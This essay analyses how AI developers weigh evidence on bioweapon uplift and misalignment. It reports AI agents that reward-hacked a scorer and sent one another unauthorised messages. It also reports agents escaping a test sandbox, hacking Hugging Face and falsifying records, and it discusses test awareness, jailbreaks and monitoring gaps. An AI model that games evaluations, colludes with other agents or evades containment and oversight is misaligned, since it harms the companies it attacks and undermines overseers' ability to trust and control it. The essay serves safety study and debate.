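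The wording of the companies' safety frameworks does little to explain this difference. Anthropic's threshold in May 2025 was a model that could help people with basic technical training make or obtain a weapon and use it, significantly more than the tools of 2023 could. OpenAI's threshold uses 2021 as its baseline and does not mention using the weapon. In the first version of its framework, published in February 2025, Meta also promised to hold back a model that gave significant uplift towards a catastrophic attack. All three companies therefore regard large uplift as a reason to act, and they differ more about what to do while nobody knows how large it is.

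Most developers had also done little to find out whether AI helps people make biological weapons. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. It apparently left out OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, a much older model.

### Why attacks have been rare

The historical record gives Zuckerberg some support. Mouton and colleagues found that only 36 of the 209,706 terrorist attacks in a global database covering about 50 years used a biological weapon, and the median number of deaths was zero. But nearly all of those attacks happened before capable AI models existed. How reassuring the record is about AI depends on why biological attacks were rare.

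Zuckerberg suggests that there is less money in biological weapons than in cyberattacks. If lack of motive is the main reason attacks are rare, better models will change little. In 2024, OpenAI researchers found dangerous information surprisingly easy to get online, and concluded that laboratory access and expertise were the likelier obstacles. If expertise is the main obstacle, a model that supplies it could make attacks more common even if nobody's motives change. Studies of past plots could help show which limit matters more, for example by counting how many groups tried to make a biological weapon and failed for lack of skill.

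Waiting for harmful examples is reasonable if the first ones are likely to be small. Most past attacks were small, which supports Zuckerberg's position. But someone who mainly fears a pandemic has less reason to wait, since the first example could be a pandemic. Waiting also relies on investigators noticing that an attacker used AI, which could be difficult if the attacker ran a downloaded model in private.

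Events in September 2026 showed that people can disagree about what counts as AI helping someone make biological weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) listed biological misuse among the activities the company had disrupted since December 2025. One scientist had asked Claude for help with a grant application for work that could make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). Such research can lead to vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that Anthropic banned the accounts of scientists who had hidden the purpose of their work, though it was uncertain of their aims.

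Someone already worried about biological weapons could call this a harmful example, while someone else could point out that nobody was hurt, the filters worked and the research may have been legitimate. Zuckerberg's essay does not define the term, so we cannot tell from this case whether his condition has been met. A definition written in advance could have settled the question, perhaps by stating whether a blocked attempt counts and what evidence of intent is needed.

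### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers call the underlying problem inductive risk, the risk of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements, because no evidence proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist must decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and how strong it must be should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought people should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

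A developer that wrongly concludes a model is safe may help someone start an epidemic, while one that wrongly concludes it is dangerous obstructs useful research and may give up sales. The usual 5% significance threshold guards against false alarms, but it allows many missed dangers when trials are small. OpenAI made this criticism of its own 2024 trial, noting that when a test is meant to warn of danger, a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

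In 2000 Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to choices that scientists make before they reach a conclusion. In studies she discussed of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer, pathologists looking at the same slides of rat tissue disagreed about which ones showed tumours. The number of cancers therefore depended partly on how they classified doubtful cases. Uplift trials involve similar choices. Amazon counts uplift only if both new and revised plans improve, which makes false alarms less likely but missed dangers more likely. A researcher who worried more about missed dangers could reasonably count an improvement in either kind of plan as uplift.

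Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and leave other people to decide what to do. He gave the example of a doctor treating a child and a vet treating a monkey, both considering the same batch of polio vaccine. They could both use an estimate of the probability that the batch was safe, but a single verdict on its safety could not serve them both, because their mistakes would have different consequences.

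The Active Site trial's headline result was no significant difference, but Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis of the same trial gives an 85.5% probability that models help with a typical task. If the uncertainty in their estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that models at least double the success rate is about 13%. A developer that acts on a 10% chance of a doubling would add safeguards, while one that waits until a doubling is more likely than not would add none. Both could accept the 13% figure and see that they disagree only about how likely a doubling must be before they act.

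Jeffrey's proposal does not remove every value judgement. The 85.5% depends on which tasks the researchers pooled and which statistical model they used. For the three core tasks alone, the figure is 77.8%. The researchers also lowered the standard for success on one task after the trial, though before they knew which participants had used AI. They gave a technical reason, and nothing suggests bias, but they still had to judge which results counted. Rudner had anticipated proposals like Jeffrey's, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability must still accept that it is the right one. Researchers can limit the problem by publishing results under several reasonable choices, so readers can see how much the probability changes.

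Jeffrey's division of labour also requires the scientist and the decision-maker to be different people. Anthropic designed its own trial, set the 2.8 threshold and then decided how to release the model. If outside researchers reported the probabilities, the company would still have to choose its standard of proof, but it would find it harder to present that choice as a technical finding.

### What a better trial could settle

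A better laboratory trial would need roughly 250 participants in each group, over three times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from the internet group's 6.6%. Researchers could use fewer participants if they chose easier tasks or measured how far people get instead of whether they finish. Including trained biologists would also help, because they are better placed to notice a model's mistakes.

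Such a trial could settle whether a particular set of models helps particular people do practical work. If it also included written planning, it could show whether success in planning predicts success in the laboratory, and developers would then know how much to rely on cheaper written tests. But the results would soon be out of date. Active Site finished its experiment in August 2025 and published in February 2026. By September 2026, Anthropic was saying that its 2025 models had been well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could no longer give the same assurance about its newer models.

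The result might also influence some developers more than others. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the extra safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, so a convincing finding of no uplift could have led it to do so. Zuckerberg's condition refers to harmful examples, which a trial doesn't produce, so even an alarming result wouldn't meet it unless he also named a level of uplift that would persuade him.

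A trial of volunteers can't measure how many people want to start an epidemic, so estimating risk from uplift takes further judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, experts and superforecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. Their forecasts of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. This is a rare case of people converging after seeing shared evidence, although some of them may simply have moved towards the group. Developers who accepted these forecasts would still have to weigh the extra risk against the medical research their safeguards might delay.

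## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and how developers read it

Zuckerberg wants to see harmful examples before he changes course on biological weapons. In cybersecurity, such an example occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Developers could all read the same accounts of the intrusion but drew different lessons from it.

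### What happened

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that AI agents had carried out from start to finish over a weekend. The agents reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. The company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

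Five days later OpenAI (2026) said the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Altman's first statement called the intrusion "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, based on AP, AFP and Reuters). OpenAI later found the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

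The scale became clear in late August, when OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that agents in training had begun leaving one another unauthorised messages in May. An OpenAI team had noticed some of this that month, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise what it meant.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that most of the agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI had first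 said that they wanted the answers to the test. The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers, but they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not help them.

The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The agents reached outside networks, but *On the Loose* (2026), by the think tank FAI, points out that the models themselves never left OpenAI's computers.

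Axios reported on 10 August that Anthropic and Meta had also described escapes during their own tests. UK AISI had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during hacking tests, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5. By then AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies at least three times, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026).

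### What each developer took from it

Altman changed his tone most sharply. In 2023 he dismissed an open letter calling for a pause as "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". After the intrusion he told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, Forkast reported. Semafor reported that he called it the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally" and said OpenAI had stopped training that model.

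In September, Amodei said he wanted slower progress because of the intrusion and because recursive self-improvement had made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer. Drawing on METR's investigation, he described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. Less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and he thinks every developer should act as if the intrusion had happened to it.

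Amodei also explained why he saw little point in slowing down in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive much, so researchers had little to study. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine and try to correct, so extra time is more useful. He has therefore changed his mind about *p* − *q*, the amount of risk a delay would remove, as well as about *p*.

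Zuckerberg drew a different lesson from the intrusion, arguing in Meta's August essay that open models make computer systems more secure. He cites Hugging Face as a company that relied on them "to patch vulnerabilities". Hugging Face says that it closed the security holes, but credits an open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, only with helping it work out what the attackers had done. (Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters for free.) The company had first tried leading commercial models, but their filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. With AI's help, the analysis took hours instead of days.

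Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that defenders need capable models they can rely on in an emergency, but weaker evidence that everyone should have them. OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models, which might have solved the problem without an open model. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

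Zuckerberg's essay mentions neither the agents' motives nor the incident involving Meta's own model. It says that if a self-improving AI shows "any indication of harmful behavior", developers should coordinate and adjust. The July agents were not improving themselves, so he can say without contradicting himself that this condition has not been met.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, treats rogue agents as a matter of engineering and responsibility. In August he said laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, and in September he put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Days later he said companies that cannot control their models should not release them, and he supported outside auditors (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). By October he was saying that developers can contain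 agents and that AI is "completely in our control" (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity*).

Nvidia also used the intrusion to promote open models. It launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools within two weeks of Hugging Face's announcement, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models. SiliconANGLE put its purchase of Hugging Face at almost $13 billion, and quoted an analyst who expects thousands of specialised open models to create more demand for computing than a few closed ones.

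Google's and xAI's readings of the intrusion are less clear, since neither company seems to have published one. Google signed an open letter, organised by Nvidia, which argued that open models help defenders. OpenAI signed it too, so we can infer little from a signature about how a company judges the danger. Hassabis had called AI-driven cyber risks warning shots two days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so the news cannot have caused that view. Musk replied "Jensen is right" to the open-models letter in July, and seven weeks later he replied that Dario was right about slowing down. Someone can hold both positions, but Musk didn't explain in either reply what he thought the agents' behaviour meant.

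No developer has published a likelihood ratio for the intrusion. The ratios below are rough inferences from what four of the leaders said.

| Leader | Hypothesis being tested | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | AI's capabilities are advancing faster than society's defences. | Above 1 |
| Amodei | Current methods leave agents misaligned in ways that will become catastrophic as they grow more capable. | Well above 1 |
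| Zuckerberg | Wide access to capable models makes computer systems more secure. | Above 1 |
| Huang | Developers cannot contain their most capable agents. | About 1 |

Much of the apparent conflict between Amodei and Zuckerberg arises because they are testing different hypotheses. Both could be true, since agents might be dangerously misaligned and open models might still help their victims. Amodei and Huang come closer to disagreeing directly. Huang thinks a laboratory that supervises its agents badly will have break-ins whether or not good containment is possible, so this break-in is weak evidence about whether containment can work. If he means literally zero when he gives the chance of catastrophe, no evidence could change his estimate, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

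Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for concluding from the intrusion's minor damage that rogue AI may not be so bad. It argues that light rain at the edge of a hurricane is no reason to expect a mild storm. Cowen's inference would be stronger if the agents had tried to cause harm and failed, but they were trying to pass a test. The minor damage therefore reflects their aims more than the limits of their abilities.

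### Facts that would tell the readings apart

The incidents at Anthropic and Meta are evidence against the view that the intrusion was a freak failure at one company. So are the dozens more that METR had documented across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. But a list of incidents doesn't show how often they happen. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that exchanged messages were a small minority, and a fair comparison would need the same totals from other developers. Companies have probably also looked harder since July, which would raise the count even if agents behaved no worse. METR wants developers to log all such incidents and investigate the most serious, which would help supply the missing figures.

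It also matters whether the behaviour came from training. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised contact between agents both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. It believes the contact grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together, and that rewards for successful cheating may have encouraged more of it. This favours Amodei's reading over the idea that the environment simply had a flaw, because a model with these tendencies might look for flaws in any environment.

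But the same finding can also support optimism, since developers can change how they train models. The test was badly suited to honest work, because OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task looks impossible. If that works on new kinds of task, the intrusion will look more like a fault that engineers could fix.

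Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned against concluding from the intrusion that alignment training had failed. Astral Codex Ten quotes him as suspecting that OpenAI had given some of the models no such training, and OpenAI had not clarified this at the time. If he is right, the intrusion is little evidence of whether the training works. OpenAI could resolve the question by publishing what training each model had received.

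There is some, but limited, evidence that such behaviour grows with capability. A summary of the investigation by Greenblatt (2026) attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI had already released, and most of the rest to a more persistent internal model. OpenAI also found that agents using more reasoning effort were the main drivers of the incident. But the two models differed in training as well as capability. A cleaner test would put several generations of models through the same sealed exercise, with the same limit on reasoning effort, and count how many tried to get out. OpenAI has since built an evaluation of this kind. If attempts became rarer in more capable models, Amodei's forecast would lose much of its support.

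The strongest evidence for Huang's view concerns ordinary precautions. OpenAI had left many of its usual safeguards off during the test. When it later gave a model the same instructions and software as the customer version, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called close attention to agents' records "101 of agent monitoring" in an interview for *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Haldar's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* likewise blames poor systems engineering more than misalignment.

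These figures are less comforting than they look. OpenAI produced the monitoring estimate after the event, when it knew what behaviour to look for. If a hundredfold reduction applied equally to every agent, it would still leave about seven attackers out of 700, and one might be enough. Monitoring also depends on accurate records, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records examined. The agents were experimenting with ways to fool the scorer, and their false entries were easy to spot, but more capable agents might make theirs harder to detect. Researchers also told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

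On this evidence, Huang is probably right that basic precautions would have stopped this attack, and Amodei is probably right that the problem went beyond one badly run test. They still disagree about whether precautions will keep up with future agents. Repeated attempts to break the improved defences could settle that, but further study of the July records can't. If more capable models kept escaping in tests run by outsiders, Huang's own rule would be a reason not to release them.

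### How far the intrusion changed positions

OpenAI changed its policy within a month. It paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned runs on hold, and adopted controls that it expects to increase the computing needed for some training by an average of 20%. Forlini reports that the company had never paused development over safety before. This response makes it hard to believe some critics' theory that the intrusion was a marketing stunt.

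The intrusion contributed to both men's new positions, but it was not the only cause, and nobody can say exactly how much it contributed. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had separately concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the attack, posed a critical cybersecurity risk, and its safety framework had already committed it to pausing in that case. Amodei's change of mind also has two causes, and he does not say whether either would have been enough alone.

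Even so, the intrusion affected both men in a way that argument had not. They had known the case for slowing down for years and had kept building. It also affected people below chief executive level. According to Astral Codex Ten, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed the petition for pacing that followed the intrusion. Meta's chief scientist and Zuckerberg work for the same company and could see the same evidence, so commercial incentives alone are unlikely to explain their different responses.

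One objection is that the people who shifted their positions were already worried. Amodei has warned about losing control of AI for years, and Altman knew the literature on AI risk well. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had been less worried, kept their views, and no leading sceptic among the developers publicly changed sides.

Bayes' rule predicts much of this pattern even if everyone reads the evidence the same way. For example, a likelihood ratio of 5 would take the worried expert from the earlier examples from 20% to 56%, which might be enough for them to favour a slowdown. It would take the sceptic only from 0.12% to 0.6%. A sceptic's unchanged policy is therefore weak evidence that the sceptic ignored what happened. The objection does show that one incident of this size was not enough to produce agreement. In public, Amodei and Zuckerberg were further apart in September than they had been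 in June.

The worried group's reaction is also puzzling, because someone who fully expects an event should learn little when it happens. Astral Codex Ten describes Altman's surprise as hard to understand. He may have expected something like this, but later or in a milder form. Or he and Amodei may have changed their public positions more than their beliefs. A company that sees no point in slowing down alone has more reason to propose a slowdown once its rivals are also alarmed, and the intrusion alarmed them all at the same time.

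Forecasts from people who do not run AI companies would help to separate these explanations. The sceptics in the 2023 debate said demonstrations would move them more than theory. The Forecasting Research Institute's most recent survey of experts and superforecasters closed in May, two months before the intrusion. If the same people gave higher risk estimates in a new survey, the event would have changed beliefs outside the companies and among people who were not already worried.

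## Developers testing one another, and outside reviews of their safety claims

Most public evidence about whether a model is misaligned comes from the company that built it. Rivals have little reason to trust a reassuring result, since the company chose the tests, ran them and decided what to publish. Developers have tried to address this in two ways. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. In 2026, some companies let outside evaluators check their safety arguments, and then began to give those evaluators office space and access to internal systems.

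### The exchange of tests in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's public models, after relaxing some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models Anthropic tested. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The two Claude models can also do this.

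| Area | What testers tried | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | Getting a model to break rules set by whoever deployed it, for example by revealing a password | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly on the password test. Claude did slightly better than o3 when users' requests conflicted with the rules. |
| Jailbreaking | Using tricks to get round a model's safety training | Claude did worse than o3 and o4-mini, though in one test it matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for grading errors. |
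| Hallucination | Asking factual questions without web access, to see whether models invent answers | Claude refused up to 70% of questions. OpenAI's o3 refused far fewer and made more errors. |
| Scheming | Tempting a model to lie, cheat or deliberately underperform in 13 staged tasks | OpenAI's o3 and Sonnet 4 did best. There was almost no difference between the companies. |

According to a summary of *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Anthropic found no egregious misalignment in any model. Anthropic also found that OpenAI's o3 behaved better than its own Opus 4 on most measures, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse than comparable Claude models, especially in how readily they helped with misuse.

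The findings that favoured a rival are the easiest to believe, because neither company had a commercial reason to report them. Anthropic reported that o3 was better aligned than Opus 4, and OpenAI reported that Claude was better at following the rules. Still, each company knew the other was about to publish results on its models, which may have encouraged both to be polite.

OpenAI acknowledged that the comparisons were not entirely fair. Its testers had found the conflicting instructions by attacking OpenAI's models, and the company then replayed the same messages to Claude. Messages chosen because they worked against one model tend to make that model look weak. A fairer test would give testers equal time to attack each model. OpenAI had also developed almost all the scheming tasks against its own smaller reasoning models, which probably gave Claude an advantage, so the near tie on scheming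 probably overstates how well Claude did relative to OpenAI's models.

Grading the responses added more uncertainty. In one jailbreak test, a user posed as a landlord who wanted to turn away families and disabled people without admitting it. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria, such as credit and rental history, and told the landlord to apply them equally to everyone. This counted as a failure in OpenAI's test, although many readers would consider the answer harmless.

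The companies' models differed most in what they did when unsure. On one set of short factual questions, the Claude models often refused to answer, while o3 nearly always tried. Yet the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was roughly the same for o3 and both Claude models. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right, while another answers all 100 and gets 50 right. If a correct answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and an error loses *w* points, the first model scores 15 − 15*w* and the second scores 50 − 50*w*, so the second scores higher only if *w* is less than 1.

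The bold model is better if *w* is below 1, and the cautious one is better if *w* is above 1. Two companies could accept every number and still disagree about which model is safer, because the harm an error does depends on how people use the model, and more tests of the same kind would not settle that. An invented drug dose could kill someone, while a wrong guess in a quiz does almost no harm.

OpenAI treated a refusal as better than an error, but wrote that Claude's caution limited its usefulness. According to MEXC, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba suggested that OpenAI's models should refuse more often and Anthropic's should attempt more answers. The dispute also matters less than the 70% figure makes it seem because, according to OpenAI, these questions become almost trivial when models can search the web.

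OpenAI also concluded from both sets of tests that reasoning models tended to do best, and VentureBeat reported that both companies had found them better at resisting jailbreaks. But Anthropic's tests placed o4-mini, a reasoning model, among the more worrying models. In OpenAI's scheming tests, reasoning models from each company had both the highest and the lowest rates, and Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on. OpenAI's conclusion is worth checking against the individual tests because OpenAI used the same report to promote its newly launched GPT-5 as showing the benefits of reasoning.

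AI News reported that Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, hoped such exercises would happen more regularly. The two companies do not appear to have published a second round. Anthropic later cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking its terms of service, though Zaremba said this was unrelated to the joint testing. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers took no part in the exchange, so it produced no evidence about the models of Meta, whose chief executive disagrees most openly with Anthropic about slowing down.

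### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Tests like these show how a model behaves in particular situations. Judging whether it could cause a catastrophe also requires evidence about its abilities and the company's safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines these kinds of evidence for models up to mid-July. It rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in the previous report, in February.

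Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at causing harm covertly, and very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. If they did have one, Anthropic argues, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

The claim about unnoticed misalignment rests on four kinds of evidence: Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with training deliberately designed to be adversarial, its knowledge of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests on them. Anthropic calls severe hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each kind of evidence alone, but "very unlikely" overall. The stronger conclusion is sound only if the four kinds are largely independent. They might not be, because if tests of the current models can miss a flaw, tests of earlier models might have missed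 it too.

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined Anthropic's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the assessment would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

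Agreement about the size of a risk can hide disagreement about its causes, and this matters when the next model arrives. Suppose two reviewers each estimate the risk by multiplying three probabilities. The figures below are invented.

| | Model is severely misaligned | It could then cause a catastrophe | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 2% | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Second reviewer | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% |

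Both reviewers would agree that the risk is 0.1%. If the next model is certainly capable of causing a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the first reviewer's estimate rises to 0.2% and the second's to 10%. METR's position resembles the second reviewer's because it is reassured largely by what the models could not yet do. Anthropic also relies partly on limited capabilities, so the gap between Anthropic and METR is probably smaller than in this example. But it should widen as models improve, unless METR comes to trust the safeguards and training more.

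METR had reached a similar conclusion in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own later tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported it doing so. A developer that quotes only METR's conclusion can therefore mislead readers about how strong its own argument was.

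Saying that a risk is probably low is a much weaker claim than saying it has been ruled out. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, but sees a 10% chance that the tests missed something and the true figure is 5%. The reviewer's overall estimate is 0.59%, almost six times the 0.1% figure, and most of it comes from the chance that the tests missed something. A developer that takes precautions when the estimated risk is above 0.5% should take them here, even though the risk is probably low.

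People on either side can therefore easily quote the October review. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can point out that METR, which takes such risks seriously, agreed that the risk was low, while someone more worried can point out that METR found the case far from adequate. Both would be right, but they could still disagree because the first acts on the best guess and the second wants a serious danger ruled out.

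Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since details of what monitoring missed could help someone evade it. But the examples are not shared evidence for the industry, because people outside METR and Anthropic can't check whether they justify the conclusion. Those people have only METR's opinion, and how much weight they should give it depends on how much they trust METR.

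### Why misalignment is harder to measure than uplift

Researchers who run an uplift trial know what counts as success, and they can compare people who have access to a model with people who don't. Researchers who test for misalignment have to find a tendency that a model may show only in rare situations, or only when it detects no sign of being watched.

Models may notice that they are being tested. During OpenAI's 2025 scheming tests, Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that a supervisor's request might be a test of decision-making under pressure. OpenAI's o3 decided that an impossible coding task was "likely a honeypot", meaning a trap. If a model that suspects a test behaves well, testers can't tell whether it would have done so unobserved. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's joint work with OpenAI has shown that such awareness affects how models behave.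 Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

A model can also be wrongly told that a real situation is a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. If the models believed their instructions, the break-ins are weak evidence that they would knowingly attack a real company, but the evidence is much stronger if they realised the systems were real and carried on. Investigators therefore have to work out whether a model believed it was in a test, as well as what it did.

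A clean result is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, as the same incidents illustrate. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the written records of what its models had done, and found three of the incidents. In August, while gathering records for METR, it discovered transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth. It then checked 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

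That later search is much more reassuring because it was much wider. But if a search catches three in four incidents, Bayes' rule implies that a clean result should cut the odds that one incident remains to a quarter of what they were. Someone who started at even odds should still see a 20% chance of an undiscovered incident.

Rare behaviour is particularly easy to miss. In 2025, OpenAI ran each of its 13 scheming tasks 100 times, for a total of 1,300 runs per model. A model that schemed once in every 10,000 runs would have an 88% chance of never scheming in these tests. At the same rate, it would scheme about 100 times in a million runs of ordinary use. Testers try to overcome this by making scenarios unusually tempting, so that misbehaviour is more common than in real life, but this works only if they guess which temptations matter.

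Developers also choose what to publish and how to present it. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Nothing indicates that this was deliberate, but the error matters because the survey was small and was part of Anthropic's case that its model was not close to automating research.

When someone else runs the test, the developer has less control over what the public learns. In August UK AISI published details of a hacking exercise in which it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic released its analysis in October, on the same day that UK AISI released an independent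 report. Two organisations that examine the same event and publish separately can contradict each other, so readers can put more trust in the findings they agree on.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside test of a finished model comes too late to catch some problems. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally long before release, and the danger depends partly on the company's own procedures. Outsiders can test an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 without its developer's permission, but they still can't see how the developer trained or used it.

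In his September essay on slower progress, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies also made a looser promise about outside evaluators in a White House accord.

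Anthropic moved first, announcing in October that it had started giving METR employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. METR's six-person team had company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Their access was nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

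OpenAI followed on 16 November by reaching agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes their tasks. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a long stretch of training by trial and error) and will set its own priorities within agreed limits. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

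The table compares the best-documented arrangement at each company.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and staff |
| Control over publication | Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings but has no veto | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
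| What evaluators can say about redactions | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect the conclusions |

Anthropic's terms have improved. It could veto METR's October review of misalignment risk, although it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had much deeper access for its November review of automated research, and it described every redaction that was important to its conclusions. Readers still can't see the redacted evidence, but they know it exists and where the argument depends on it.

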